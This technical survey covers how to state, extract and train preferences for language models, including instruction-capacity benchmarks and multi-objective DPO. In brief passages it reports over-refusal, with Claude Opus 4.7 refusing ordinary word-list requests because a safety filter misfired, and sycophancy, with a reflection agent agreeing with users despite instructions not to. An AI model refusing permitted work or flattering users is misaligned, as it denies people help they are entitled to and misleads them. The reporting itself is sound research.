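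3. The program keeps one rule from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair. It votes for one of the two replies or marks the rule as irrelevant, and the program compares these votes with the raters' choices.
5. The program drops rules that do not help, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

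After a trial on synthetic data with known rules, the researchers turned to AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of outputs that four raters had judged. GPT-4o derived principles from 65 pairs and then used them to judge 65 new ones. The principles made the preferences readable but slightly reduced accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of raters 68.5% of the time when it used the principles, and 72.6% of the time when it was simply asked for the better output.

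GPT-4o already shared most of these raters' preferences, so the test left little room for improvement. The researchers therefore reversed every label, so that the losing reply counted as the preferred one. Agreement with the reversed labels was 26.9% without principles and 66.4% with them. The gain is large, but the single rule "pick the worse reply" would solve the reversed task, and taking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice gave 72.3%. The experiment shows that a short text can override a model's default choices, but it is weaker evidence of how much detail the text can capture.

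Findeis and colleagues ran a test closer to the clinic's problem, using two groups of people from the PRISM dataset, which contains choices by raters from many countries. Raters born in one region had liked a certain model more than other raters did, and raters born in another region had disliked a different model. The lists extracted for the first group favored concise replies, while those for the second often favored more detail.

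With the first group's list, GPT-4o matched 77.2% of that group's choices, up from 58.3% with no list. With the same list, it matched only 37.9% of the second group's choices, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. The second group's own list helped less, raising agreement from 57.1% to 61.5%. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tested the lists on the same 30 and 80 pairs they had used to produce them.

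This result suggests changing the second premise. Sometimes several preferences are difficult to handle because they contradict each other, and then a longer prompt doesn't help. The clinic would need a separate prompt for each group of patients, as with trained signals.

Movva and colleagues first looked for the ways in which paired replies differ, and only then checked which differences were associated with the preferred reply. They used a standard program to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second model applied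 that description to other pairs, and the researchers discarded the description if the results did not match the feature.

Finally, they estimate the effect of each feature on the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ( α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ )

The value z_j is how much more reply A shows feature j than reply B does, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and β_j is the effect of interest. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long replies from being counted as an effect of feature j.

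Across the seven datasets, the features recovered an average of 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. One dataset also contained the raters' own explanations, which the method had not used. 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the rated pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. Movva and colleagues report finding more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI did.

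The 67% is an upper estimate of what a prompt could convey, because the predictions use the features' numerical values and a description of a few words loses some of that information. Even so, the result is evidence against a strong reading of the second premise. Datasets with tens of thousands of choices contained a few dozen describable habits, and about four at a time accounted for most of what a reward model could predict.

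A readable list also lets developers reject a preference. After finding that LMArena users voted against refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. A plain "good" label would not have shown them which pairs to correct.

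A fixed list suits preferences that apply everywhere, such as tone, but is less suited to medicine, where most of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one conversation. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead trains a model to write new criteria for each request. Its 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports, chose one from each pair, and gave a reason of one to three sentences. The training used only the choices. If this method also worked in medicine, experts would still have to make the choices but would not have to write the criteria.

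In automatic prompt optimisation, a program proposes many prompts, tries each on examples with known answers, keeps the best and often asks a model to revise them for another round. Findeis and colleagues regard their own method as a kind of automated prompt generation, and the trial stage made a large difference in their results. When they kept random rules instead of tested ones, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval data fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. This kind of search can find differences in wording that people would not predict, like the one between "Behave" and "Respond" in the inoculation experiments. But it still needs a score to optimise, and a score that favours long replies will tend to produce a prompt that asks for them.

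### What extraction misses

Extracted principles describe patterns in raters' choices, which may have little to do with the raters' reasons. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that mentioning sustainability made a reply 34 points less likely to win. Most of those raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment was an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the replies gave sustainability advice to people who had asked about other things. A developer who copied the pattern into a prompt would have told the model to avoid the subject even when users asked about it.

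Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists may fit the same choices equally well. The clinic's data might support "prefer short replies" as strongly as "prefer replies without Latin terms" if the drafts with Latin terms were also the long ones. Someone who knows the nurses has to decide between them, or write new drafts, some short with Latin terms and some long without them.

Inverse constitutional AI can lose rare preferences altogether, because its default settings drop any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. If only one patient in twenty describes an emergency, the method could discard the rule about ambulances, which the clinic most needs to keep. Findeis and colleagues make a similar point about social and cultural biases, which often affect only small parts of a dataset. They advise collecting more data, generating more candidate rules and looking beyond the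 top of the ranking.

No method can find a preference that the pairs never tested. If every draft at the clinic names the guideline, we can't tell from the nurses' choices whether they care that it is named. Movva and colleagues check separately which preferences the pairs can test, and a developer can run this check before paying for any ratings. They found that PRISM's replies differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Replies in another dataset, built from the same instructions to raters, differed more in content. Its makers asked one model for four replies with diverse values, while PRISM took its replies from 21 models.

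The most serious gap for a specialist field is correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Their method could show the clinic that nurses like replies that name a guideline, but it probably wouldn't detect that they reject replies naming the wrong one.

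The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Extraction can spare experts much of the writing, but they still have to make the choices and check what the method infers from those choices.

### Applying a specialist text

Even after experts have written the text, a model still has to apply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialist advice. Each conversation comes with three versions of a written policy. The model reads the conversation and the policy and has to list every rule the chatbot broke, usually about six.

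The first version of the policy (L0) contains rules that the model can check separately. The second (L1) adds exceptions, which can excuse a broken rule, and conditions, which can make an acceptable action a violation. The third (L2) rewrites the policy around invented concepts, so the model has to learn their meaning from the text.

The main measure, the rule matching rate, gives partial credit for a nearly correct list. Let G be the set of rules that the chatbot really broke, FN the number of these that the model missed, and FP the number it listed wrongly. The list passes at a threshold τ if

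max(FP, FN) ≤ (1 − τ) · |G|

The score is the average pass rate over thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. If the chatbot broke six rules and the model missed one, the list passes only at 0.7 and 0.8, so it scores 0.5.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the ten general models in this June 2026 study, at 54.2%. Its list was exactly right in 34.9% of cases. The researchers also tried an easier procedure, having the model judge one rule at a time. The table compares the two procedures for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a smaller model made to apply a user's own safety policy.

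| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | Safeguard, whole policy | Safeguard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: separate rules | 16.1 | 70.7% | 64.5% | 56.8% | 65.3% |
| L1: exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 56.8% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 64.7% |
| L2: invented concepts | 33.0 | 32.9% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Average | | 54.2% | 55.5% | 23.6% | 52.4% |

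Judging rules one by one more than doubled the smaller model's average. GPT-5.5's average barely rose, because it did much better on policies with exceptions but somewhat worse on policies with separate rules. Part of the benefit comes from the work Zhang and colleagues had already done to gather the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. A clinic that wanted the same benefit would have to sort its own exceptions first.

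Giving models more time to work also helped with the harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5 from low to very high reasoning effort added 14.5 points on L2 and 5.5 on L1, but little on L0. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 55.2% to 60.4% when it ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in steps.

The mistakes on L0 often came from matching words without checking who had said them or why. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot had endorsed. On L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed other details that ruled it out. An expert can reduce some of these errors by stating in the prompt exactly when an exception applies.

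SafePyramid probably overstates the difficulty of ordinary medical text, because a clinic rarely invents its terms and most of them will have appeared in the model's training data. The sharp fall on L2 could be partly due to the policies growing longer from level to level, or to a different language model having written each version. Spotting violations in somebody else's conversation is also a different task from writing a reply that contains none.

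Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested replies directly. They took 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications for their models, financial regulations and laws on AI transparency. For each obligation that an AI system could meet or break in a single response, they wrote four test messages, ranging from a plain request to an attempt to provoke a violation. A judge model then marked the replies. The compliance score is

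CAS = 1 − Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

where v_i is the average violation of rule i, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a clear breach. The weight w_i is 5 for rules that the document states as requirements and 1.5 for recommendations.

GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 0.708 on the company specifications and 0.461 on the transparency laws. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar gap. The two Claude models' scores varied less between kinds of document, and the uncertainty was too large to establish any difference. Replacing the judge changed one model's score by as much as 0.216, although the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. The laws also supplied only about 20 usable rules.

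The judge behind these scores was given the rule, but the tested models apparently received only the test messages. The scores therefore do not show that models follow legal text badly when it is in the prompt. A low score may mean that the model's ordinary behaviour differs from what the law asks, which is a reason to write the requirement into the prompt.

But copying the law would often not be enough. Rhodes and Singer used three models to classify which obligations an AI system could comply with in a single response. The share was 68.0% for company specifications, 32.3% for transparency laws, 25.4% for financial conduct rules and 16.0% for analytical reports. A human expert who checked a sample disagreed with some of the classifications, but correcting for the errors widened the gap between the specifications and the reports.

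Laws score low here because they usually address the company. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A chatbot cannot carry out that design duty, so before the clinic can use such a rule, someone who understands it has to turn it into an instruction such as "Tell the patient that you are an AI system."

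## Measuring how many rules a prompt can carry

A clinic can know exactly what it wants and state it clearly, yet still have more rules than a model can follow at once. Xue and colleagues did not measure this limit, but other researchers did in 2025 and 2026. Their estimates range from about six rules to about 5,000, and much of the gap arises because they tested different kinds of rules and counted success differently.

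### Two pass rates

The per-rule pass rate is the average share of individual rules that a response satisfies. The joint pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy every rule at once. For m responses, each written under k rules, let s_ij be 1 if response i satisfies rule j and 0 if it does not. Then

per-rule pass rate = (1 / mk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ s_ij

joint pass rate = (1 / m) · Σᵢ ( s_i1 · s_i2 · … · s_ik )

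The product in the second formula is 1 only if the response satisfies all its rules. If every reply from the clinic's assistant broke exactly one of the nurses' four rules, the per-rule pass rate would be 75% and the joint pass rate would be zero.

The per-rule rate is a fair measure for matters of style, since a reply that runs slightly long is still helpful. For a set of rules that no reply may break, such as those on emergencies, the clinic needs the joint rate.

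If every rule has the same pass rate p, and rules fail independently of each other, the joint pass rate is p raised to the power k. Small differences in p then matter a great deal:

| Per-rule pass rate | Joint, 4 rules | Joint, 10 rules | Joint, 20 rules | Joint, 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

For an even chance of satisfying 80 rules, a model needs a per-rule rate of about 99.1%.

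*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rules fail independently. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks and adds one to ten rules that a program can check, such as rules about keywords, length or punctuation. The researchers first predicted how often a model would follow all the rules by multiplying the rates at which it followed each rule on its own. At ten rules, this prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead multiplied the rates measured with the other nine rules present, the error fell to 2 points.

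Failures were therefore close to independent, but each rule became harder to follow when combined with others. In an extreme example from a programming test in the same paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Both models are old, but a clinic that tests its rules one at a time could still badly misjudge how well a model will follow them together.

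### Thousands of required words

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (July 2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must contain between 10 and 500 given words, and a program checks for each word. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the 500 words on the longest list.

The models declined in three ways as the lists grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout were among the models that fell quickly and then levelled off, including only 7% to 15% of the words. o3's accuracy dropped partly because its reports were short. At 500 required words, they were about 1,500 tokens long, so roughly every third word had to come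 from the list.

Those scores are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun of the test. Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents and is reporting its own experiment, but it has released the code and data. It first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves. Newer models included every word when given 500, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000.

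Other models failed earlier, and not always by forgetting words:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. It also refused many requests outright, apparently because some combinations of ordinary words set off a safety filter.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that, it sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

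GPT-5.5 itself sometimes stopped partway through very long lists and explained that the request was impractical, which is hard to argue with.

Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, and it acknowledges that including words is a proxy for following other instructions. Its headline figure is also the share of individual rules followed. A report that contains 99% of 5,000 required words leaves out about 50, so few of these reports, if any, can have followed every instruction.

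### A dozen mixed rules

Few real prompts are just lists of words to include. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tests a wider range of rules. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of rule that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain letter, beginning sentences in alphabetical order, or including a table of a given size. Each prompt contains 1 to 12 rules, and the software that builds the prompts rejects combinations it detects as impossible.

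Across 15 models, the average per-rule pass rate at k rules closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

The models followed 72% of rules that appeared alone, and each additional rule reduced the average share followed to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight rules, and its predictions for 9 to 12 rules were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

The joint pass rate fell much faster. It dropped below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three rules or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

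In the paper, models given eight rules satisfied 41% of individual rules and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of responses. If each rule had an independent 41% chance of being satisfied, all eight would be satisfied in only 0.08% of responses, about one-seventieth of the observed rate.

The explanation is that an average over unequal models cannot stand in for each of them. Imagine one model that follows all eight rules every time and another that never follows any. Their average per-rule rate is 50%. Their average joint rate is also 50%, although 0.5 to the eighth power is 0.4%. The real models differed almost as widely:

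| Model | Per-rule rate, 1 rule | Per-rule rate, 8 rules | Eighth power of that rate | Joint rate falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 17% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 0.007% | 4 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 0.1% | 2 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | almost 0 | 3 rules |

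Multiplying separately for each of the 15 models and then averaging gives about 1.5%, which is closer to 5.7% but still too low. Prompts also vary in difficulty, and one with eight easy rules has a much better chance than the average suggests. Failures can also occur together. When a model refuses to answer, it breaks most of the prompt's rules at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts they failed. Writing the wrong number of sentences also breaks every rule that depends on that number.

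Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between the failures of two rules was only 0.067. That seems right for most pairs, but a prompt with eight rules contains 28 pairs, so even weak correlations can noticeably raise the joint rate.

Some of the low scores also reflect the test conditions. Most models could write only 4,096 tokens, including any visible reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus could write 16,384, and the higher limit moved it from tenth place to second. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its final answer in the requested way only 47% of the time, so the program often scored its reasoning along with its answer. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus are probably the better guide to what a careful developer could get from a 2026 model.

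### Eighty rules in any format

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules in July 2026. The model had to write a short essay. Five fixed rules set its length, first word, closing sentence and number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules named words to include or avoid. Each figure in this table is a joint pass rate over 160 responses.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
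|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, four of the 800 responses were fully correct. The models may still have followed most of their rules, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, with independent failures, would get all 80 right in only two or three responses out of 160.

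The decline was steeper than multiplication alone would produce. Claude Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules corresponds to a per-rule rate of about 99.4%. At that rate, it would have written a fully correct essay 77% of the time at 40 rules and 60% of the time at 80. It actually did so 23.8% of the time at 40 rules and never at 80, even though the added rules concerned only single words. As in the experiments by Harada and colleagues, each rule became harder to follow as the list grew. The essay's fixed length may have contributed, since more required words had to fit into the same space.

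Eliav wrote the rules as markdown (with headings and bullet points), plain text, continuous prose and a table. None of these formats prevented the collapse. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text, and Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. Format made more difference for Gemini Flash. With 80 rules, its per-rule rate was 10.7 points lower for prose than for plain text and 15.0 points lower for a table. Many of the affected responses contained a fragment of the model checking its rules instead of an essay.

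It can matter more whether the rules go in the system prompt or the user's message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's score by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A clinic can test both positions cheaply, but it can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

### The order of the rules

Order variance is how much success changes when a model gets the same signals in a different order. Writers often put the most important rule first, and IFScale offers some support for this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists and peaked at around 150 to 200 words, where the models clearly followed earlier rules more often. Above 300 words, most ratios fell back to between 1.0 and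 1.5, as overloaded models missed words throughout the list.

With shorter lists, the effect of a rule's position may be too small to matter. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in success. Other studies have found larger effects, but in different directions. According to Kutomanov's (2026) review in *Instruction Capacity*, one experiment with lists of required words found that GPT-4 favoured the early words and Llama 3 8B the late ones. Another found that models did best when the rules ran from hard to easy. Putting the vital rule first is a reasonable default, but testing a few orders on the model the clinic will use is better.

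### Why the answers differ so much

GPT-5.5 came first in both Arize's rerun and Vasileva's benchmark, so the choice of model cannot explain why the limit was near 5,000 rules in one test and six in the other. The kind of rule explains much more. Averaged over all models and prompt lengths, Vasileva's models obeyed a ban on a specific word 90% of the time and included a list of required words 80% of the time. They hit an exact word count at most 15% of the time. A model can insert a missing word almost anywhere, but any edit can change the word count. With each added rule, the pass rate for rules about structure also fell about twice as much, relative to its starting level, as the pass rate for rules about words.

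Vasileva argues that joint success collapses for easy rules too, because it fell to about 1.5% at 9 to 12 rules even on the easiest third of the prompts. This is weak evidence, since a 12-rule prompt uses a third of all the rule types in the benchmark, and so even the easiest of these prompts probably contained several hard rules. Arize's results suggest that a prompt with only easy rules can be far longer.

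The clinic's wishes do not match either test very well. Naming the guideline is much like including a required word, and "short" leaves more room than an exact count. There is less evidence on rules about manner, such as using plain words, because programs cannot check them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an AI agent that helped people to reflect. The length of its replies changed with the limit in its prompt. But it validated what people said in 51.7% of its turns, although it was instructed not to be overly agreeable, and an instruction to challenge them apparently had no effect. A prompt can therefore fail on a single rule that goes against a strong tendency of the model.

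The tests also differ from most prompts because every rule applies to every response. The clinic's rule on emergencies, by contrast, matters only when a patient describes one. With a prompt of 80 rules, the model might need to satisfy only a handful at a time, but it would still have to recognise which ones apply. SafePyramid showed that this is difficult when rules have exceptions. Kutomanov's review reports one encouraging result for realistic requests. GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in 77.9% of cases in AdvancedIF, a set of dialogues written by experts with up to 20 criteria each.

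A model judged those dialogues, however, and the scoring method can change the result as much as the rules do. On ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues compared their checking program with GPT-4o as a judge. With five rules, the joint pass rate was 57.4% under the program and 81.5% under GPT-4o. With ten rules, the rates were 21.3% and 65.7%, so the decline was less than half as large under GPT-4o.

Judges may be lenient because they face the same overload as the models they judge. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models judged 500 scenarios against 57 rules from OpenAI's specification for its own models. They generally reported fewer violations of a rule when they saw all 57 rules than when they saw that rule alone. A developer who uses a model to check whether responses follow a long prompt should have it check each rule separately.

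Partial credit has a similar effect. When a rule required every word in the response to be different, the models in Vasileva's study scored 78.6% with partial credit but fully satisfied the rule only 28.4% of the time. Checking programs also make mistakes. Vasileva's audit found that the checker for one type of rule, which asks for items in the right order, wrongly failed about 27% of a sample of near misses because it could not parse the model's numbering.

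Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tests on models released since September 2026, and the jump between IFScale and Arize's rerun took less than a year, so the limits may already be higher. The closest recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November that tested reliability on simple questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on repeated attempts and on closely related versions of a question. Most of the errors involved images, so the study is weak evidence about long prompts, but it shows that the newest models are still less likely to get a whole set of answers right than a single one.

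### What helps

Vasileva found that asking three models to plan before writing had no consistent effect compared with a control that had the same larger output allowance but no request to plan. With planning, GPT-5.5's joint pass rate fell below 50% at seven rules instead of eight. The larger allowance alone raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit from three rules to five.

Harada and colleagues found, however, that reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning, and that DeepSeek-R1 went through its instructions one by one before answering. A model that already does this may gain little from also being told to plan.

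Asking a model to check and revise its own response worked somewhat better. It raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Vasileva also let three other models try each prompt five times and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every rule. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

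1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds 30% of the time should then succeed 83% of the time in five attempts, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains in the experiment were 22 to 24 points, where the formula predicted 51 to 54. The five drafts nearly always differed in wording, but they tended to break the same rules. Retries also require a way to pick out the correct draft. A program can do that for a word limit, but the clinic would need a nurse or a judge model to decide which draft is plain enough.

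Repeating the rules may be more effective in a long conversation, where models gradually stop following them. Kutomanov's review cites a test with 50-turn dialogues in which success fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several. In an earlier test with up to 20 turns, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share that models followed by 22.3 percentage points. A 2026 study found that a reminder at the end of the prompt often restored joint success to 90–100%.

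A developer can also shorten the list. Eliav recommends splitting a prompt of more than about 40 rules across several steps or adding a separate check, though the paper did not test either. Ordinary software can enforce some rules, such as an output format or a sentence that every reply must contain. The clinic could have a program add the guideline's name and leave the tone to the model.

None of these methods helps when two rules contradict each other. Vasileva tested this with impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". The models were very consistent about which rule they broke. They included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and nearly always broke the letter ban. When one rule demanded digits and another banned them, they usually obeyed the ban. Nothing in these prompts gave either rule priority, so the outcome depended on the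 models' tendencies. A clinic that asks for replies that are both brief and thorough, without saying which matters more, also leaves the choice to the model.

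## Stating a trade-off when preferences conflict

Suppose 60% of the clinic's nurses prefer brief replies to routine questions and 40% prefer detailed ones. The clinic shows them pairs with one reply of each kind and records their choices but not who made them. If every nurse always picks the kind she prefers, brief replies win 60% of the comparisons. With β at 0.1, the formula for RLHF and DPO given earlier turns this into odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, in favor of a brief reply. The trained model writes a brief reply 98% of the time, so the nurses who prefer detailed replies have almost no influence on it.

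Pooled choices also hide how much each side cares. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give each type of rater a separate reward. A rater of type u prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r_u(A) − r_u(B)). The pooled data show only the average over all types, where q_u is the share of raters of type u:

P(A beats B) = Σ_u q_u · σ( r_u(A) − r_u(B) )

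Real nurses are not perfectly consistent. Suppose the first group, 60% of the nurses, values a brief reply 2 points above a detailed one and picks it 88% of the time, while the other 40% value a detailed reply 4 points above a brief one and pick it 98% of the time. Brief replies then win 54% of all comparisons, so DPO favours them, but the average reward favours detailed replies because 0.6 × 2 is less than 0.4 × 4. A clinic whose nurses all shared the same slight preference for brief replies could record the same 54%, and there the average reward would favour brief replies. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that no method can reliably learn from anonymous choices how replies rank by average reward.

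Pooling raters' preferences can favour a reply that few people strongly prefer. In one example, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours the medium one. DPO ranks replies by how often a random rater prefers them to a random alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developers showed raters. Changing how often each answer served as an alternative altered the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys.

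### What a label on each choice adds

If each stored choice is labeled with the nurse's group, trainers can give each group its own signal, and the model can learn both preferences. If they want one model for everybody, they can also work back from the 88% and 98% to the 2 and 4 points and calculate the average reward. But that calculation treats consistency as strength of feeling, so a nurse who reads carefully may appear to care more than a colleague who clicks in a hurry.

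Shirali and colleagues tested the value of such information for a single shared model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF data relabelled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium text respectively. After DPO on anonymous choices, the model's ranking matched the average reward in 67.4% of test cases. Training on pairs where all three types agreed raised this to 71.7%. The researchers got this agreement by resampling the simulated choices until they matched, which a clinic can't do with nurses.

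They also prove that, with more than three types, any such direct loss that is guaranteed to find the best average model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Those pairs matter most for the clinic. They suggest a more practical approach, which is to train a reward model for each type and average the rewards.

Many datasets lack the necessary labels. According to *MixDPO* (2026), HH-RLHF has no public information about who rated each sample, whereas the makers of PRISM and the newer Community Alignment dataset collected information about their raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 at first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, and that its makers later released the individual scores.

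### Setting a rate of exchange

Averaging the groups' rewards gives every patient the same compromise. The clinic could instead let each patient choose, but "be brief but thorough" would not tell the model what to do. A warning about side effects makes a reply more thorough and less brief, and the phrase does not say whether the warning is worth 30 extra words. "Brevity matters more" gives an order of priority but still no rate of exchange. A weighted reward supplies one:

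R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, y), with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here rᵢ scores the reply on objective i, and wᵢ is the importance of that objective. With weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for thoroughness, a reply has to gain four points of thoroughness to make up for one lost point of brevity. Three imaginary drafts show the effect:

| Draft | Brevity | Thoroughness | Total at 0.8 / 0.2 | Total at 0.5 / 0.5 | Total at 0.2 / 0.8 |
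|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

All three drafts lie on the Pareto front, the set of options where improving on one objective means getting worse on another. A weighted sum may miss parts of this front. If the medium draft scored 0.5 on both objectives, neither of the other drafts would beat it on both, but no choice of weights would select it.

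A model conditioned on the weights, M(y | x, w), takes them as input, so one model can serve patients who want different trade-offs, but it has to learn what the weights mean during training.

### Asking for a score

An early method put requested scores into the input instead of weights. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, placed tags such as "Helpfulness: 5" before the user's request. They first trained Mistral-7B to predict responses labelled with the ratings they had received, much as Quark labels bands of scores. A second stage used DPO, with a total score deciding the winner of each pair:

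R = Σᵢ ωᵢ gᵢ, where gᵢ = −λᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| if the tags set objective i, and gᵢ = pᵢ if they do not

The response's rating is pᵢ, the requested level is cᵢ, and ωᵢ and λᵢ are fixed weights. If the tag asks for a helpfulness of 3, a response rated 3 beats an otherwise equal one rated 5. For objectives without a tag, a higher rating is always better.

The objectives were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GPT-4 scored the finished models from 1 to 10:

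| Requested level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first stage only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, first stage and ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Helpfulness, both stages | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |
| Honesty, both stages | 5.36 | 6.86 | 6.32 | 8.34 | 8.80 |

The full method gave by far the widest range of helpfulness, but levels 4 and 5 were almost the same, and requesting honesty level 3 produced less honesty than requesting level 2. Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control taught in the first stage, so a developer who adds general preference training afterwards should check that the requested levels still control the output.

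Each request also affected the other objectives. With the tag for maximum helpfulness, the model scored 7.11 on helpfulness and 3.37 on harmlessness. With the tag for maximum harmlessness, it scored 4.09 and 7.30. Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 over the three objectives, well above DPO's 6.38, but they switched to the best tag for each test. With a single tag throughout, the average ranged from 5.92 to 6.71. The advantage over DPO therefore depends largely on knowing which tag to use for each question.

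### Training on weights

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put actual weights into the input, in a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Each training step works as follows:

1. A program draws random weights, rounded to one decimal place, and adds them to a request.
2. The model writes two replies.
3. A separate reward model for each objective scores both replies without seeing the weights.
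4. The reply with the higher weighted total becomes the winner, and DPO updates the model.

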